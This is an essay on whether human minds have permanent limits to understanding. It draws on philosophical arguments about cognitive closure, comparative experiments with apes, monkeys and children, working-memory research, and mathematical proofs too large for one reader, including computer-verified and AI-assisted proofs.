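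In *A sliver of reality*, the physicist David Wolpert (2022) suspects that his dog can't imagine that its food comes in cans made from processed rocks, or that airplanes made from similar rocks leave the white trails in the sky. He asks whether the dog could ever find out that such ideas exist. His longer essay, *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (Wolpert, 2022), extends the comparison to a paramecium, a single-celled pond organism. A paramecium can't conceive of a question, let alone answer one about physics. Perhaps people are missing something as far beyond questions and answers as questions and answers are beyond a paramecium.

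One of his reasons for suspecting this is evolutionary. Thinking uses a lot of energy, so we would expect natural selection to give animals no more intelligence than they need. But people discovered general relativity, which our ancestors didn't need to survive. Our abilities evidently extend far beyond the tasks they were selected for, and we can't infer how far from the pressure to save energy.

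Wolpert also points out that human mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols, which may be a narrow format for describing reality. There aren't enough finite strings to give every number its own description. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list, even an infinite one, can include every infinite decimal, whereas all finite strings fit on a single list. But computers work with finite strings too, so unless physics permits a mind that can handle infinite ones, all minds share this limit.

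The comparison with animals is weaker than it looks because, although every other known species has limits, none has anything like human language or writing. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, which can do only what their design allows, while people are like universal computers. We know of no species that could write and still reached a permanent limit on what it could understand, but this is little evidence against such limits, since humans are the only species we know of that can write. Wolpert concedes that nobody can settle the question now, but suggests that our successors might.

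### Is consciousness closed to us?

McGinn goes further than most, because he names a problem that he thinks people will never solve. It is how the brain produces consciousness. He is sure that an explanation exists. Some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, must account for consciousness, and P would seem quite ordinary to anyone who understood it. But he argues that people can't form the concept of P, because none of their ways of forming concepts leads to it:

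1. Introspection, or attention to one's own experience, acquaints people with pains and colours but not with how these depend on the brain.
2. The senses present things in space. They can reveal a brain's shape, colour and moving parts, but no spatial property we can imagine would make it clear why a brain has experiences.
3. Scientists can infer things they don't observe, usually by extending what they do observe. For example, they arrived at the idea of a molecule by thinking of ordinary objects and making them very small. But to explain physical observations of a brain they need only more physical properties, so they never have a reason to introduce P.

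One objection to McGinn's claim about inference is that scientists who study consciousness use both brain data and introspection. They ask people what they are experiencing while a scanner records their brain activity, and then look for a theory that accounts for the reports and the recordings together. McGinn may be right that nobody could discover P from the brain alone or from introspection alone, but that doesn't rule out discovering it from both.

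McGinn also has an argument about bats, which find their way by echoes. A complete theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces a bat's experiences. McGinn says we can't understand that theory because we would have to grasp what those experiences are like, and people can form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have. But understanding an explanation may not require this. A scientist born blind can learn how eyes and brains distinguish red from green, and can predict which colours somebody will confuse, without knowing how red looks.

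In a footnote, McGinn uses examples like these to deny that rationality, once a creature has it, can extend to every concept, which directly contradicts Egan. The blind scientist reasons as well as anyone, but no amount of time or paper will teach her how red looks. This seems to be a real qualitative difference between her and a sighted person, but it has nothing to do with intelligence. Bats know what their echoes are like and people don't, yet bats aren't more intelligent than people. So such cases give us no reason to think that a more intelligent mind would understand things that people can't.

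If McGinn's main argument works, tools won't help people solve the mind-body problem, because a better scanner would only give the senses more pictures of things in space. Chomsky's argument is most plausible for an unaided brain, but McGinn's would apply whatever instruments people built. It would also apply to most superintelligences. He says in another footnote that enormous frontal lobes would bring our descendants no closer to a solution if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. A mind that could solve the problem would have to think about brains and experiences without relying on either source, as people think about numbers, and McGinn leaves open whether such a mind is possible. So his argument doesn't support Yudkowsky's idea that greater size would bring new insights.

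### Picturing a thing and understanding it

Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that McGinn confuses the ability to find a true theory with the ability to make intuitive sense of it. Each can exist without the other. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy was easy to grasp but false. Quantum mechanics predicts experimental results extremely well, though even physicists find it bewildering. The true theory of consciousness might be useful and just as bewildering.

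This is a fair criticism of McGinn's argument about the senses, which relies on our failure to imagine a property that would satisfy us. It is less fair to his argument about inference, which is about how scientists form concepts and doesn't depend on how they feel about the results.

People can understand things they can't picture. Boudry and colleagues give the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Most people can't visualise one, but they can work out how many corners and edges it has. If you slide a square out of its plane, it traces out a cube. The cube has the square's corners in their starting and final positions, which makes 4 + 4 = 8. It has the square's edges in both positions, plus one edge traced by each moving corner, which makes 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. If you could slide the cube in a fourth direction, the same reasoning would give a tesseract with 8 + 8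 = 16 corners and 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 edges. Anyone who follows this can work out that the five-dimensional equivalent has 32 corners and 80 edges, and can explain why.

Something similar happens to students of quantum mechanics. According to Boudry and colleagues, beginners have to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results. Experts often know roughly what to expect before doing the full calculation, and can sense that a conclusion is wrong before they can say why. They come close to passing de Regt's test, which requires scientists to recognise a theory's consequences without exact calculation. They still can't picture a particle in two places at once, but understanding probably doesn't require that.

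However, Vlerick and Boudry set a lower standard than this. They hold that people have access to some part of the world if they possess an accurate and coherent theory of it, even if nobody grasps the theory. *An Evaluation of McGinn’s Thesis of Cognitive Closure* defends McGinn on this point, arguing that an accurate representation isn't enough without an inner grasp of it. Suppose people had a correct theory that they could only run on a computer, and nobody could foresee any of its predictions. Vlerick and Boudry could count that as a success for science, but it wouldn't support Egan's claim. Vlerick and Boudry also acknowledge that they have refuted only McGinn's argument and have not shown that people have access to everything.

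### What tools add

Boudry and colleagues think the debate has focused too much on single, unaided brains. People use film to detect X-rays, which they can't see. Scientists use mathematics and computers to model the Earth's climate, which none of them could do in their heads. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of how the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, was found, but Boudry and colleagues argue that physicists understand the discovery collectively.

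In one thought experiment, alien anthropologists visit the Earth 40,000 years ago. They might report that human brains evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, and so could never understand curved space-time or quantum mechanics. Human brains have changed very little since then, and universities now teach both subjects. This is strong evidence against any argument that infers a permanent limit directly from our evolutionary origins. It is weaker evidence that there is no limit, because our only examples are theories that people managed to reach.

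Comparisons are another kind of tool, and people can build new ones on old ones. To explain how a planet stays in orbit, Isaac Newton asked his readers to imagine a cannonball fired from a high mountaintop. Once people were used to the idea that planets orbit the Sun, Ernest Rutherford could use it to describe electrons in an atom. Physicists later dropped Rutherford's picture, but it helped them find a better one. A mind that can build comparisons this way isn't confined to the ideas it was born with, though somebody has to be able to think of each new comparison.

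Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who declares a problem permanently closed to humans must show that no possible combination of tools would bring people closer to solving it. Nobody could show that, since nobody knows what tools people will invent. McGinn can reply that every instrument must deliver its results through the senses, but most others who argue for such limits have no similar reply. However, Egan's claim covers everything any mind could understand, so his opponents' failure to prove a particular exception is not enough to establish it.

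If people do have a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect it to resemble a swamp more than a wall. Each advance would take more effort than the last, but progress would never have to stop. Progress can continue forever and still have a limit, though. If each decade of study added half as much understanding of a theory as the decade before, people would keep improving for as long as they studied but would never reach twice what they had learned in the first decade. A mind that could go beyond that limit would have a qualitative advantage over them.

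## Experiments on animals, children and adults

Nobody has shown that any existing mind can understand things that people never could. The closest case researchers can study is the difference between apes and humans. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about six million years ago, and human brains are roughly three times as large as those of other great apes. If a general increase in brainpower is what lets people do algebra, a further increase might bring further insights, as Yudkowsky expects. But algebra may instead depend on a single ability that a creature either has or lacks, in which case Egan may be right that people already have the one that matters.

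### Apes and toddlers take the same test

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about objects. In some, the participant had to keep track of a hidden reward as an experimenter moved it around. The other six were about people. In one, the participant watched someone solve a problem and then tried to solve it. The table gives some of the scores.

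| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks about objects | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Telling from a noise where the reward is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All tasks about people | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution someone has shown | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

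The children tied with the chimpanzees on the tasks about objects and scored twice as high on the tasks about people. Herrmann and colleagues reasoned that if humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead by about as much on both. They concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, and that children use these skills to acquire everything else their society knows. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that an analysis of the scores found no general factor, meaning no single ability that raised an individual's results across all the tasks. They think this rules out the idea that humans just have "more cerebral horsepower".

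The tie between the toddlers and the chimpanzees doesn't show that the two species have the same general capacity, because the chimpanzees were much older. They were ten years old on average, whereas the children had been talking for about a year and had most of their mental development ahead of them. Herrmann and colleagues also point out that the children were better at some tasks involving hidden causes, such as the one with the noise. An ability to reason about unseen causes, including other people's thoughts, might therefore be what sets humans apart.

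In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that greater capacity can explain even the children's lead in social learning. Learning by watching takes more memory and attention than learning alone, because the learner has to keep up with the demonstrator. In an experiment they describe, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned from others how to open a puzzle box in one or two stages, but only children aged three or four copied the three-stage solution. If apes couldn't imitate, they should have failed at the shorter solutions as well.

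Tests like these measure what animals and children can do on a particular day. To find out whether a difference is quantitative or qualitative, researchers have to give the weaker learners more time and see whether they catch up.

### Three monkeys and some brackets

In the sentence "The cat the dog chased ran", one statement sits inside another. Linguists call this kind of nesting recursion, and some have proposed that the capacity for it is what separates human thought from animal thought. Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, tested this proposal without using language.

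Four brackets appeared in random places on a touch screen, and the participant had to touch them in the right order. Everyone first learned two orders, { } and { [ ] }. The screen then showed a new combination, two round brackets and two square ones, and the experimenters accepted any answer. A participant who had learned only that opening brackets come early and closing ones late would produce the crossed order ( [ ) ] as often as the nested order ( [ ] ), while one who had noticed that one pair goes inside the other would prefer the nested order. Touching the brackets at random would produce the nested order only 8 per cent of the time.

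Ten American adults nested the brackets in 93 per cent of trials. Tsimane' adults, from an indigenous people in Bolivia, did so in 63 per cent, although they had no formal training in mathematics or reading. American children aged three to five did so in 43 per cent, and three rhesus monkeys in 26 per cent. The monkeys did better than chance, but they produced the crossed order just as often as the nested one, so they had probably learned only which brackets come early and which come late.

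Ferrigno and colleagues then asked whether the monkeys lacked the capacity or only needed more examples. They argued that no amount of exposure would make up for a missing capacity. They trained the monkeys on two more lists and tested them on another new combination. This time the monkeys produced 49 nested orders and only 19 crossed ones. Two of the three now clearly preferred nesting, while the third put the pairs side by side. In a final test with brackets they had never seen, one monkey, Beyoncé, still preferred the nested order.

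On this task, the difference between people and at least one monkey was quantitative, because more practice removed it. The monkeys needed an average of 1,368 attempts for each of the first two lists, while the children, who had watched the experimenter touch the brackets in the right order, could move on after getting three out of five right. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how often each individual followed the nesting rule, and the estimate for Beyoncé, one of the monkeys, was higher than those for two thirds of the human participants.

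Three monkeys are too few to show how common the ability is, and nesting one pair inside another is only a small step towards human language. But the result is a reason not to infer a permanent limit from a first failure. Children with better working memory nested the brackets more often, whereas age made almost no difference. The sample was small, but this suggests that the children who did badly were limited by working memory, not by the lack of a special faculty for recursion.

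### When more practice stops helping

Other animals have had plenty of practice without catching up with humans. In one experiment that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe, animals saw three wooden objects and had to tip over the odd one out to find food. Chimpanzees took 2,208 attempts to get nine out of ten right, monkeys took 3,508, and children aged three to five took about 200. Cats and raccoons were still doing no better than chance after 4,800 attempts.

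Another study followed a child and a bonobo who had similar experience of language from an early age and who both learned to use a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months of tests, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes, the smallest units of meaning, such as "dog" or the plural "-s". The bonobo's average began at 1.15 and stayed there. He understood more than he could produce, and could tell a request to put water in the coke from one to put coke in the water. But he had trouble when asked to give someone two foods at once. Even apes with more than four years of language training average about 1.6 words per utterance.

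If Yudkowsky is right, we should expect the same pattern in people whom a superintelligence tried to teach. But the length of an ape's utterances doesn't directly measure its understanding, and the ape may have had little desire to say more.

Tools can also move such a limit. To see that a pair of identical cups is like a pair of identical shoes, an animal has to compare one relation with another. Apes and young children often fail such tasks. Chimpanzees who have learned a token for "same" and another for "different" do much better, perhaps because they can compare two tokens instead of two relations. Cantlon and Piantadosi think the tokens help by reducing how much an animal has to hold in mind at once. The tokens are a limited version of Egan's notebook, and they help an animal that Egan would place below the threshold.

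In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that speed isn't enough. He imagined a dog's mind running extremely fast and doubted that a thousand years of living as a dog would produce any human insight, though he allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. The cats and raccoons give his guess some support, since they learned nothing from thousands of attempts at a puzzle that a small child solves.

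Egan can agree with Vinge about the dog. It can't write anything down, ask a question or follow an unfamiliar rule on purpose, so it falls below Egan's threshold however fast it thinks. Vinge's example would count against Egan only if a fast human would be stuck in the same way, which is the point in dispute. The example does refute the simpler idea that minds only ever differ in speed.

### A new ability or a larger capacity?

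In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that human and animal minds differ in kind, whereas Charles Darwin had said they differ in degree. They accept that humans and other animals are biologically continuous, but see a sharp break in the ability to reason about relations between relations. They compare minds to a physical symbol system, a term from early artificial intelligence for a system that combines symbols by rules, whatever the symbols stand for. They argue that people come much closer to being such a system than any other animal does.

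Egan needs a break of this kind. A creature that can apply rules to any symbols can reason about particles or prime numbers as well as food, rivals and mates. If humans gained this ability and apes didn't, we can explain the step from ape to human without supposing there are other steps like it.

Several psychologists replied in the same journal. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, pointed out that nobody yet knew which early experiences lead children to reason about relations. Animals that had the same experiences might reason better too. Suddendorf (2008) thought the break looks sharp only because our closest relatives, such as *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals, have died out. If they were alive, people could try to teach each species arithmetic and algebra. The threshold claim would look much weaker if each species got further than the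 last and then stopped, and much stronger if every species either stopped early or could go on to learn everything that people can.

Cantlon and Piantadosi think that an increase in information capacity, rather than a single new ability, produced language, mathematics, complex tools and other human abilities. They define information capacity as the amount of information that a mind can store, and pass between its parts, in a given time. Their evidence is that other species have some success at almost every ability that people have called uniquely human, but usually fail once a task involves more items or steps. Children get better at such tasks gradually. On one account, they can deal with a single relation at about age one, two together at two, three at five and four at eleven.

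Cantlon and Piantadosi also explain how a small increase in memory could have a large effect. Someone who sees the sequence ABAB may notice that it repeats, but AB and ABA give no sign of this, so a learner who can hold only three items at once can't find the pattern. They used a computer model to compare each possible sequence with the shortest program that would print it. For very short sequences, no program was shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner could only memorise them. Patterns began to appear once the learner could use more than four or five items.

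On this theory, differences in how much information brains can hold lead to differences in what they can understand. Cantlon and Piantadosi add that some rules and patterns are too long or complex for even adult humans to comprehend. If so, a mind with a larger capacity might understand them.

But the model describes learners without paper. If a sequence repeats a block of fifty symbols, you need at least a hundred symbols to see the repetition, which is more than anyone can hold in mind. With two copies of the sequence on strips of paper, you can slide one along the other until they match. Cantlon and Piantadosi also mention a theorem that computers with more memory can solve more problems, but a person's notebook counts as memory. An ape can't make up for its small memory this way, because it would first have to learn to write and read its own notes. So the theory plausibly explains why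 apes fall behind people, but it doesn't establish that people with paper would fall behind a larger brain for the same reason.

### How much is due to culture?

Individual brains may account for less of the difference than they seem to. Nobody invents language, numbers and farming alone. People learn them from others, make small improvements and pass them on. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human brilliance comes from this sharing of information across communities and generations (*What Makes Humans Smart?*, Harvard Magazine, 2023). The academic article *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) contrasts this process with "innate brainpower or raw computational capacities", which it says are not the source of human brilliance.

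There is good evidence that culture supplies abilities that look innate. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, studies across cultures have shown that the ability to think of exact numbers, which psychologists long assumed all humans have, depends on tools such as number words. European explorers had brains as good as anyone's, but they starved in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for many generations, because they didn't know how to hunt the local animals or make the right clothes.

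A forum post called *Limits to Learning* takes the idea much further, arguing that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having an instinct to imitate, and that the difference in individual intelligence is "small to none". The bonobo who grew up with a keyboard is a problem for this view, because he had much the same exposure to language as the child but learned much less from it. Cantlon and Piantadosi say that apes can't reach the level of a human child even when they get more direct social input. Culture may have produced most of what people know, but some difference in the brain must still explain why people can absorb it and apes can't.

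A more moderate version of the cultural account helps Egan. It holds that a modest change in the brain allowed people to learn from one another without limit, and that culture produced the rest of the difference between us and chimpanzees. The gap in knowledge between a modern physicist and a chimpanzee would then be very weak evidence of how far apart their brains are. We couldn't infer from it that a brain three times larger than ours would be as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees.

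### Would it be a coincidence?

Even if humans did cross a threshold, there could be another one above them. Some people argue that it would be strange if there weren't:

1. Intelligence increased gradually during human evolution.
2. The first species able to build a civilisation did so before it had time to become much more intelligent.
3. So people are probably not far above the lowest level that can support a civilisation.
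4. It would be a remarkable coincidence if that level were also high enough to understand everything that any mind can understand.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a point similar to the third. He thinks humans are probably the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilisation, and that they filled that role because they got there first.

The usual reply is that there is no coincidence if civilisation and understanding depend on the same ability. If a species must be able to use symbols for anything at all to build a civilisation, and this ability is also enough to understand anything, then the first species to reach one threshold would automatically have reached the other. Something similar happened with computers. The American army paid for ENIAC, finished in 1945, mainly to calculate the paths of artillery shells. It turned out to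 be universal apart from its limited memory. This was no coincidence, because a machine flexible enough for a wide range of calculations is usually flexible enough for any calculation.

The second premise is also weaker than it looks, because people had brains of about the modern size for at least 200,000 years before anyone farmed. So civilisation didn't begin as soon as brains were large enough, and humans may be further above the minimum needed for it than the premise implies.

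The reply still lacks a reason to think that general use of symbols is enough for understanding. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, people use symbols well because they can hold several things in mind at once, and that number could always be higher. The coincidence argument is a fair reason to doubt that humans happen to be above the last threshold, but it is weak against someone who can say what that threshold is and why there is no higher one.

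### How much adults can hold in mind

If there is another threshold above humans, it might involve working memory. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the limit at about seven items. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that it is closer to four when people can't rehearse or group the items. Baboons reliably do better than chance at remembering a series of three or four locations, and people at up to six, which is a surprisingly small lead given how much more humans have achieved.

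Graeme Halford and three colleagues (2005) measured something closer to understanding in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, which examined how many variables people can relate to one another at once. Suppose a fertiliser raises a field's yield more on sand than on clay. This is an interaction between two variables, fertiliser and soil. If the difference between sand and clay is greater in wet years, three variables interact. The type of crop could be a fourth, and ploughing a fifth.

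Halford and his colleagues showed graphs of such interactions to 30 people used to reading this kind of data, and asked them to complete sentences describing the graphs. They did noticeably worse with four variables than with three, and no better than chance with five. The researchers concluded that the limit is about four variables. Since the participants had the graphs in front of them, they failed because they couldn't combine the numbers, not because they forgot them. This is what Striepe's objection to Egan would lead us to expect.

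People get round the limit on working memory by grouping several items into one, which psychologists call chunking. In a study published in 1980, a student practised memorising digits for more than 230 hours, and his span rose from about seven digits to 79. He was a keen runner, so he turned groups of digits into running times, and then put those into larger groups. When the experimenters switched to letters, he could remember only about six. He had learned to fit more digits into each item, but his working memory hadn't grown.

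Chunking also works for relations. Speed relates a distance to a time, but physicists treat it as one quantity and can then define acceleration as the rate at which speed changes. Similarly, someone faced with the five variables could first work out how much more the fertiliser helps on sand than on clay, and write down this number for each combination of weather, crop and ploughing. She would then only have to see how the number varies with three variables, which Halford's participants could usually do.

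According to Halford's own theory, while you treat several things as a single chunk, you can't see the relations between them. You can unpack the chunk, but then you lose sight of the larger picture. Someone who works with the fertiliser numbers can understand each stage and move between stages, but never sees all five variables at once. Whether this matters depends on what understanding requires. If she can explain the result, apply it to a new field and predict what will happen there, it is hard to say what she is missing. It would be different if nobody could divide an idea into stages without losing the point, but the experiment wasn't designed to find such an idea. Halford's participants also worked on the problems in a single session, whereas Egan allows people as long as they like.

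Paper also helps people understand language. Most people can't make sense of "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed" when they hear it, but on paper they can match each noun with its verb: the mouse saw the chef, the chef attacked the senator, and the senator laughed. Anyone who has worked this out understands the sentence and could write one with ten levels. In *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025) found that adults who learn a nested pattern can extend it to deeper levels than they practised. A person can grasp a rule even if its longer results are too much to hold in mind.

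### Does ability ever stop mattering?

The threshold claim is easy to confuse with psychologists' "threshold hypothesis", which is that above a certain level of ability, further ability makes no difference to what people achieve. Kimberley Ferriman Robertson and colleagues (2010) tested this hypothesis in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, using a long-running American study of mathematically gifted children. By the age of 13, the children had taken the mathematics section of the SAT, a university entrance exam meant for 17-year-olds, and had scored in the top 1 per cent for their age.

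More than twenty years later, the researchers compared the top quarter of this group with the bottom quarter. Those in the top quarter were more likely to have a doctorate, scientific publications and patents, although everyone in the bottom quarter had also been exceptionally good at mathematics. The top 1 per cent covers about a third of the whole range of ability, so the differences within it are large. The psychologists' threshold hypothesis is therefore false, at least for these measures and this range.

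The threshold claim could still be true, because patent counts don't show whether some people can never understand ideas that others can. A mathematician who understands new ideas twice as quickly will probably publish more papers, even if her slower colleague could eventually understand the same ideas. Careers are also competitive and short, so small differences in speed can have large effects on them. To test the claim, the researchers would have had to give people from both quarters the same difficult theory, with as much teaching and time as they wanted, and see whether some of them never understood it.

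### Deutsch and Patel on differences between people

Deutsch thinks that differences in understanding between healthy people are differences in software, and that anyone could change theirs. He makes exceptions for brain damage and for people who reach the limits of their memory or speed. In his interview with Deutsch, Patel objected that between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans were in the lowest band of a national adult literacy survey. He said these people couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing.

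The results of the American government's 1992 survey are less bleak than he suggested. According to its report, many people in the lowest band could do simple tasks like adding up a deposit slip, though others couldn't. A quarter of the people in the band were immigrants, many of whom may have been just learning English, and most people in the band had left school before finishing. Time and teaching could remove these obstacles.

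Deutsch replied that if the problem affects 24 per cent of people, it is "definitely not hardware". He gave no good reason for this. More than 24 per cent of Americans are short-sighted, and that is a hardware problem. He was more persuasive on culture. Someone who grew up thinking in terms of pride and fear rather than logic would have to learn much more than a new vocabulary to understand quantum computers, but could learn it. History offers some support for this. For most of it, very few people could read, and an observer might have concluded that the rest were incapable of learning. As *Limits to Learning* points out, modern literacy rates show that they lacked training, not ability.

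Patel also asked why people who do badly on literacy tests tend to have less demanding jobs and lower IQ scores, if these differences come down to their choices. Deutsch answered that calling a job cognitively demanding already assumes an explanation. He said that in a country where every good job required Mandarin, his friend Brett Hall would end up in a bad one, and people might wrongly blame his brain.

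Patel next said that skull size correlates with IQ at about 0.3, and that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at 0.8, about as closely as one person's scores on two different days. If intelligence were software that people pick up from those around them, twins in different homes should differ much more. Deutsch suggested that some unknown feature of the twins, perhaps in their appearance, might lead both sets of parents to treat them alike without realising it. This is possible, but he didn't say what the feature was, and it would have to reliably have the same effect on families that had never met. Patel's explanation, that genes affect how well a brain works, is much simpler.

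But Patel could be right about the twins and still be wrong about what people can understand. Twin studies measure how far genes account for the differences between people under present conditions, not what would happen if conditions changed. A child born with the genetic disorder phenylketonuria usually becomes severely disabled on an ordinary diet but develops normally on a special one. Deutsch said that software can be partly genetic without being fixed. Even if twins have similar scores, every pair might also be able to learn quantum computing, with one pair taking a year and another thirty.

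To refute Deutsch, Patel would need to find healthy adults who want to understand something, have excellent teaching and every kind of aid for many years, and still stop improving well short of understanding it. They would be real examples of the adults Nagel imagined, whose mental age stays at nine. Deutsch would need to show that people from the lowest band of the literacy survey can learn quantum computing once someone finds the right way to teach them, or at least identify what in their software is holding them back and change it. Neither man offered such evidence, which would be expensive to collect because the teaching would have to go on for years.

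## Theories and proofs too large for one reader

Nobody has taught a group of adults one difficult theory for ten years to see whether some get permanently stuck. But whole professions have spent decades on ideas that baffled them at first, and we know what became of many of those ideas.

### Quantum theory in the classroom

In 1900 the German physicist Max Planck found he could explain the light from hot objects only by assuming that they give off energy in fixed amounts. For the next 25 years physicists had rules that worked but no theory to explain them. Werner Heisenberg found one in 1925, but it worried him that in his theory position times momentum did not equal momentum times position. His colleague Max Born remembered that matrices, which mathematicians had used since the 1850s, multiply this way. Paul Dirac published a textbook on quantum mechanics in 1930, and by the 1960s undergraduates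 were routinely learning the subject.

Students of quantum mechanics learn, for example, why opening a second slit can stop electrons from reaching part of a screen. The theory assigns a number, called an amplitude, to each route to a point on the screen, and you add the amplitudes and square the sum to find how often electrons arrive there. The result is 4 where the amplitudes are 1 and 1, compared with 1 for either slit alone, and 0 where they are 1 and −1. A student who understands this can work out an unfamiliar case, such as a slit that lets through only half the amplitude. The dark places are then no longer completely dark, because 1 − ½ is ½, and its square is ¼.

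Physicists still don't agree on what the amplitudes describe. Before a detector registers an electron in one place, the theory assigns amplitudes to many places, and no account of how many places become one is generally accepted. In the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome happens, each in its own branch of the universe. In the Copenhagen interpretation, roughly speaking, the theory only predicts what our instruments will show. In a 2025 survey of more than 1,100 physicists, 36 per cent preferred Copenhagen and 15 per cent preferred many worlds.

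This part of the theory has stayed obscure for a century, despite excellent teachers and plenty of paper, and Yudkowsky could cite that in his favour. But physicists may lack evidence rather than ideas, because most of the interpretations predict the same results for every experiment we can now perform. We also don't know of any other mind that has settled the question. The history of the rest of the theory favours Egan. Some of the best physicists took 25 years to find the central ideas, and an ordinary student can learn them in a year or two from someone who already understands them.

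### Proofs that nobody could check alone

Some results in mathematics are hard for a different reason, which is that their proofs are too long. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with more than a thousand hours of computer time. The argument runs as follows:

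1. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries.
2. It can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, we could merge that country with a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours, and separate the two again. The three neighbours use at most three colours, so one is left for the country.
3. Similar but longer arguments rule out many other arrangements of countries.
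4. Appel and Haken drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements and showed that the map must contain at least one of them. A computer ruled out each one, so there is no such map.

Anyone can understand this strategy, but no person has worked through all the cases. A patient reader with a large notebook could, and would then be certain of the theorem without knowing why every case works out. In 1997 four other mathematicians cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a computer checks the entire argument. This work made the proof shorter and more certain but hardly any clearer. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, says that a conceptually clear proof is still missing, according to HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, a Japanese report on interviews with mathematicians. Such a proof may not exist. If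 the theorem is true only because all the cases happen to work out, there is no deeper reason for a superintelligence to find.

The classification of finite simple groups is much longer, and people wrote nearly all of it. A group is a collection of moves that can be combined and undone, like the turns of a Rubik's Cube. Simple groups can't be broken down further, and all finite groups are built from them, roughly as whole numbers are built from primes. Under the classification, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

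About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills more than 10,000 journal pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who led the effort, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one part had a serious gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004 with about 1,200 more pages. Specialists knew the overall plan and their own parts of the proof. Heidari and Mohseni would count this as group understanding only if newcomers could acquire it, which became doubtful as the experts aged and few students took up the subject. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon therefore began a shorter, more orderly version of the proof, which had reached ten volumes by 2023.

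In early November 2026 the start-up Axiom Math announced that its AI system had translated the whole classification into a form that a computer can check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the original proof as one that "no human had fully understood". Axiom said it had found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. If so, a hundred people who each knew part of the proof had together got it right, which is good evidence that groups can reliably handle arguments too large for any one member.

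The Kepler conjecture, from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the grocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. In 1998 Thomas Hales, with his student Samuel Ferguson, reduced the problem to about 5,000 local arrangements and had a computer rule them out by solving some 100,000 optimisation problems. A dozen referees worked on the proof for four years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct, but that they couldn't check all the computing.

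Hales then spent eleven years, with about twenty collaborators, on a version of the proof that a computer could verify from the axioms up. They finished in 2014. An idea from the mathematician Christian Marchal had simplified the argument by then, but it still relies on a computer for its many cases. The same problem in eight dimensions turned out to be easier. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska solved it in about two dozen pages by finding a single function with the right properties. Nobody has found anything comparable for three dimensions or shown that it can't exist.

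### What a computer check establishes

Most of this checking now takes place in Lean, a programming language that began at Microsoft in the early 2010s. The writer of a Lean proof spells out each deduction in enough detail for a small program called the kernel to check it against basic logical rules. The kernel could have a fault, but as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same fault is unlikely to appear in all of them. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians care about, because the kernel would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

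The kernel's check shows that a proof is correct but gives nobody any insight, though translating the proof for the check sometimes does. In 2020 the German mathematician Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a theorem of his that he considered very important but didn't entirely trust. He said he had been unable to keep all the objects in the proof in his "RAM", and he expected readers to have the same trouble. While a team led by Johan Commelin was breaking the proof into small pieces, Scholze came to see what made it work, which he hadn't known when he wrote it. Scholze, one of the best mathematicians alive, had reached the limit of his working memory, and Lean and the team got him past it.

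### An AI proof that people could use

In spring 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi had posed sixty years earlier, number 1196 on a website that collects Erdős's problems. The problem concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another. For example, 6, 10 and 15 form a primitive set, but adding 30 would make it no longer primitive, because 6 divides 30. Each number *a* has a weight of 1/(*a* log *a*), where log is the natural logarithm. The conjecture was that if every number in a primitive set is very large, their weights add up to at most slightly more than 1. Jared Lichtman, an expert on the subject, had shown that the total can't be much more than 1.399.

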